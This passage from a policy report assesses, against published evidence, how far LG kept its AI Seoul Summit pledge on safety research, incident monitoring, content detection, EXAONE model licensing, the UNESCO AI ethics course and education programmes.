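The earliest evidence on AI-generated content is LG's letter to Senator Warner, sent two weeks after the pledge, which describes watermarking and detection research. The public had little access to LG's generative models then, so there were few LG outputs to identify, but both access and output have since grown.

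LG's researchers have since published WaRPAD, a method for detecting AI-generated images. It makes small changes to an image's fine texture and measures how much a vision model's internal representation shifts. The shift tends to be larger for generated images than for real photographs. The method has the advantage of not needing retraining for each new image generator, but it covers only images, and LG AI Research still describes its integration into LG's internal standards as a future step. The promise could be called only partly documented because the accountability report contains nothing on watermarking or on labels in LG's own products, although on a loose reading, research is enough to "work towards" a method.

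LG has published the least evidence for the promise to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The accountability report contains no procedure for investigating or disclosing an incident and no count of past ones. LG publishes contact addresses, and its service managers tell the task force about risks that users might face, but neither is monitoring of what goes wrong after release. LG Electronics does list a monitoring system for its own AI.

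An incident process would be especially useful for models that anyone can download, because LG can't recall the copies. The first K-EXAONE's licence banned harmful uses and let LG order users who broke its terms to delete the model. K-EXAONE 2.0 has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't ban harmful uses.

### Whether LG has a safety framework

LG calls its work on K-AUT an "AI Safety Framework", which could mislead somebody looking for the kind of document that the Frontier Commitments require. K-AUT covers severe risks, such as biological weapons, AI systems that replicate themselves and the evasion of human oversight, but its criteria are for judging whether a single answer is acceptable. They don't set a threshold for how dangerous a model would have to be before LG stopped developing it or refused to release it.

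LG has published no pass mark for KGC-Safety, so it doesn't supply a threshold either. None of the accountability report, the K-EXAONE technical report and the K-EXAONE 2.0 model card sets one. LG could have published a framework elsewhere, but it would be odd to leave it out of an annual report on AI safety and ethics.

The closest thing to a halt condition is a rule in LG's project management system that a project can't move to its next stage until the team completes the impact assessment. However, the team only has to complete the assessment, regardless of the results, and some teams evidently carried unfinished fixes into later phases. LG U+ has a stronger check because it decides whether each AI service is suitable for launch or operation, but it is a separate company and did not sign the pledge.

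The AI Basic Act probably doesn't make up for LG's missing framework. By Choi and colleagues' count, K-EXAONE's main training used only about 1.5% of the Act's computing threshold, and K-EXAONE 2.0, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, is probably well below it too. LG never signed the Frontier Commitments, so the table below doesn't count the missing framework against the company.

| Promise | Published evidence | Date | Who checked it | Verdict |
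|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety research | Papers on video errors, AI graders and image detection | 2025 | Conference reviewers | Documented |
| 2. Internal risk policy | AI ethics impact assessment and K-AUT | 2024 onwards | LG only | Documented |
| 3. Use of internal and outside evaluations | Training on red-teaming failures; ROK-FORTRESS scores for K-EXAONE 2.0 | 2025 and July 2026 | LG; Lee and colleagues tested only the first K-EXAONE | Documented |
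| 4. Monitoring and response to incidents | None | None | Nobody | Nothing found |
| 5. Cooperation on safety | Presentations at events of the South Korean and Japanese safety institutes | 2025 | LG only | Documented |
| 6. Identifying AI-generated content | Letter to Senator Warner; WaRPAD image detector | June 2024 and 2025 | Conference reviewers, for WaRPAD only | Partly documented |

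## Checking the innovation and inclusion promises

LG made its most specific promise at the AI Seoul Summit outside the Business Pledge. On 22 May 2024, the day of the pledge, LG AI Research signed an agreement with UNESCO at the summit venue to produce a free online course on AI ethics. Unlike the pledge's promises on innovation and inclusion, the agreement came with dates. It also counts as evidence of whether LG kept the pledge, because signatories promised to join international efforts to build AI skills. LG (2024) presented the agreement as a way to put two of the summit's themes, safety and inclusion, into practice.

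### The UNESCO course

The partners planned to set up an advisory group and start on the curriculum in 2024, present interim results at the Paris summit in early 2025, and release the course in late 2025, according to LG AI Research.

LG and UNESCO met the Paris date. LG AI Research's *[AI Accountability Report on AI Ethics EP.1] Inclusive AI* describes a joint session there in February 2025, where they shared interim results with about 300 people. The advisory group may have started late, since the accountability report lists its launch among the achievements of 2025. The course was certainly late. In February 2026 the accountability report put its release in the first half of that year, while LG AI Research's *A New Benchmark for Trust at the India AI Summit* gave May. LG and UNESCO missed both dates and launched the course on 20 July 2026, according to 이 (2026) in *LG-유네스코, 전 세계 무료 AI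 윤리 강좌 선보인다*. It is available on the education platform Coursera.

None of LG's 2026 announcements mentions the original target. LG AI Research's *LG and UNESCO Globally Launch the Global MOOC on Ethics of AI* notes only that the launch came two years after the agreement. A reader who started there would not learn that the course was more than six months late, so finding the earliest document helps when checking a dated promise. The delay did little harm, though, and the partners delivered what they had promised.

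The course has ten modules, on subjects such as fairness, privacy, the environment and governance. More than 450 people in 39 countries applied to lead the modules, and LG and UNESCO chose ten experts. Fifteen advisers from universities, UN bodies and civil society met three times. The partners also ran a competition for examples of good practice. LG AI Research says in one place that it selected more than 120 cases from 37 countries for the course, but elsewhere it gives the same figure for the cases it received, so it is unclear how many of the cases learners see.

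Coursera describes UNESCO's *Global MOOC on the Ethics of AI* as a nine-hour course in 11 languages for people without advanced technical knowledge. It lists 38 videos, 20 readings and two assignments. Two assignments provide little practice for a course meant to teach developers skills they can apply at work. LG and the Korean National Commission for UNESCO planned to pilot more practical training in South Korea in the second half of 2026, then extend it to between five and ten universities in 2027. It is unconfirmed whether the pilot has begun.

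Enrolment has been respectable for a specialised subject. UNESCO's course page showed 8 learners just before the launch and 7,999 by early August. By 25 August the number had reached 13,516, with an average rating of 4.6, according to Coursera. However, many people who enrol in free online courses never finish them, and the page gives no completion figures. It also gives no breakdown by country or profession, so it is unclear whether the course is reaching the developers and policymakers LG had in mind.

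The pledge probably didn't cause LG to make the course. LG had signed its first agreement with UNESCO in November 2023, six months before the summit. The partners used the summit to announce the project and the next summit as a deadline for interim results.

### EXAONE models and their licences

LG began opening its generative models to outsiders in August 2024, when it released EXAONE 3.0 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its parameters. By December 2025 the EXAONE models had passed 8.8 million downloads, and developers had made more than 300 derivative models, by LG AI Research's count. The number of users must be lower, because one developer or automated system can download the same model many times.

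LG AI Research considers this sharing part of responsible conduct. In the accountability report, its co-heads argue that AI tends towards a winner-take-all market, in which a few early movers could gain the rewards while everyone else depends on their technology. They argue that wider access to advanced models would reduce that risk. The laboratory makes a similar case for sharing its practices. It published red-teaming results for EXAONE 3.5 so that other researchers could learn from them, and it contributed its AI ethics impact assessment to the UNESCO course as a case study.

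This is a reasonable argument, especially for universities that could never afford to train such a model. But its force depends on how the licence lets people use the model, and for most of this period the licences allowed little. LG called EXAONE 3.0 and 3.5 "open source models" in February 2025, although open-source licences normally allow commercial use. The licence for EXAONE Deep, a reasoning model LG released the following month, allowed only research.

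The first two columns below come from the entries *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.1* and *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2* in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences. The third is the standard open-source licence that LG adopted for K-EXAONE 2.0.

| | Version 1.1 (EXAONE Deep, March 2025) | Version 1.2 (EXAONE 4.0, July 2025) | Apache 2.0 (K-EXAONE 2.0, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
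| Permitted use | Research | Research and education | Any, including commercial |
| Use to improve other models | Forbidden | Forbidden if they compete with LG's | Allowed |
| Rights in the model's outputs | LG owns them | LG claims none | LG claims none |
| Can LG withdraw permission without cause? | Yes | Yes | No |

Version 1.2 was an improvement for schools and universities, which could now teach with EXAONE without asking LG for approval. Companies still needed a separate agreement, or could pay to use the model through LG's startup partner, FriendliAI.

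The older terms still affect researchers. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026), a paper on building expert AI, came with data that others could reuse freely, except for the outputs derived from EXAONE, which had to stay under the research-only terms of version 1.1.

These restrictions weaken LG's argument about dependence. A university that built its research on EXAONE 4.0 could lose its permission at any time, and a startup couldn't sell a product based on the model without LG's agreement. Both would depend on LG instead of on an American or Chinese company. LG also can't easily defend the ban on commercial use as a safety measure, because both licences had separate clauses against harmful uses. LG could have kept those clauses and let businesses use the models.

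Apache 2.0 has no commercial limits, as The Korea Times (2026) also reported, so the strongest objection to LG's earlier releases doesn't apply to K-EXAONE 2.0. The remaining obstacle for small organisations is the model's size. Even at one byte per parameter, its 750 billion parameters take up about 750 gigabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least ten AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. A small firm could much more easily run the 1.2-billion-parameter version of EXAONE 4.0, but LG AI Research announced the new licence only for K-EXAONE 2.0.

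LG had good reasons to release these models even without a pledge. The government supplied computing resources for K-EXAONE, as *K-EXAONE Technical Report* acknowledges, under a programme to develop South Korean foundation models. LG was one of five companies chosen to lead a consortium, and only two will remain after evaluations that run into 2027. Publishing a strong model helps LG show that it should be one of them. LG also sells AI services, so it benefits when many developers know EXAONE. The pledge may have made LG more willing to open its models in August 2024, but the timing alone is weak evidence, particularly as LG must have begun work on EXAONE 3.0 well before then.

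### Education programmes

LG's education programmes reach about 40,000 people a year and had reached 140,000 by the end of 2025, according to LG AI Research. At that yearly rate, LG would have taught about 64,000 people between the pledge and the end of 2025, so it probably taught more than half of the 140,000 before the pledge.

Most participants in LG's education programmes are school pupils. LG Discovery Lab gives free lessons to more than 33,000 of them a year, and LG AI Research oversees the development of its programmes. LG Aimers, for people aged 19 to 29, combines teaching with competitions on real data from LG companies and has had more than 17,000 participants. LG also trains its own employees. The LG AI Graduate School, which grew out of an internal academy from 2022, received education ministry approval in 2025 and offers accredited master's and doctoral degrees.

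The last two programmes best fit the promise to train AI professionals, and they also benefit LG most directly. Successful Aimers teams can skip the first stage of screening when they apply to LG companies, and the graduate school teaches employees to solve problems from LG's businesses. Both programmes are useful, but a large technology group would have good reason to run them even without the pledge.

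LG AI Research describes its education work as a way to bridge socioeconomic gaps. The most relevant figure is for the Visiting AI Lab, which taught 842 pupils at 12 middle schools in remote and underserved areas in 2025, equivalent to about 2% of the people LG teaches each year. The visits may have helped those pupils, but the number taught doesn't measure whether a gap narrowed. LG would need to compare what pupils in those areas and elsewhere knew before and after the lessons, and its published figures don't include such a comparison. If pupils in well-served areas took most of the other places, the programmes as a whole could have widened the gap.

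The school visits are still the activity the pledge is most likely to have prompted, because they take staff time and bring LG little obvious business. Their start date is unconfirmed, and LG has not linked them to the pledge.

### Small firms, developing countries and vulnerable groups

The evidence on small firms is mostly about selling EXAONE. FriendliAI provides the commercial service for EXAONE 4.0, and in December 2025 LG AI Research agreed to work with the AI company Nota AI, which can bring EXAONE to more kinds of devices and use it in its products for transport and industrial safety. The company expects "new commercial opportunities" from this. These deals are collaboration, and the pledge doesn't require LG to lose money on them. But no evidence was found of LG AI Research funding startups or giving them technical advice outside such deals, though the pledge lists both as examples.

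The UNESCO ethics course is the main evidence on developing countries. Its advisers include people from the University of Pretoria in South Africa, Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico and a digital university in Senegal, and an African AI organisation contributed to the teaching. Researchers in developing countries can also download EXAONE. K-EXAONE 2.0 supports ten languages, including Spanish, Portuguese, French and Vietnamese, but not Arabic, Hindi or Swahili. The course can help people use AI well, but it does little for laboratories that can't afford to run a large model. We found no evidence that LG provides computing power, money or research partnerships to universities in poorer countries.

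We found no LG AI Research service designed for vulnerable groups, such as older or disabled people. The closest match to the promise about daily life is the interior ministry's choice of EXAONE 4.5 to analyse public safety reports, which could help anyone who reports a hazard. Other LG companies may offer services for vulnerable groups, but they didn't sign the pledge.

There is more evidence of work on social problems. In August 2024 LG released EXAONE Path, an open-weight model for medical research, and the use of EXAONE 4.5 in drug reviews is another example. At a UN summit in July 2025, LG's Youchul Kim said EXAONE had cut the time needed to find a treatment suited to a particular patient from two weeks to one minute. Even if that figure is right, it describes the speed of one step, and patients benefit only if the treatments are good and doctors use them.

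The verdicts below follow the same rules as those for the safety promises, so they concern whether LG acted, not whether its actions worked.

| Promise | Published evidence | Reason to act without the pledge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Investment in advanced models | K-EXAONE and K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research's main purpose; government programme | Documented |
| 8. Work with small firms and startups | Agreements with FriendliAI and Nota AI | More customers for EXAONE | Partly documented |
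| 9. AI for traditional industries | Products for manufacturing and finance | Demand from LG companies and other customers | Documented |
| 10. Training and university links | LG Aimers and LG AI Graduate School | Recruitment and staff training | Documented |
| 11. International capacity, including in developing countries | UNESCO course; downloadable models | UNESCO partnership since 2023 | Partly documented |
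| 12. Services for daily life, especially for vulnerable groups | EXAONE 4.5 for public safety reports | Public-sector business | Partly documented; nothing found for vulnerable groups |
| 13. Solutions to social problems | EXAONE Path; help with drug reviews | Medical research and public-sector business | Documented |
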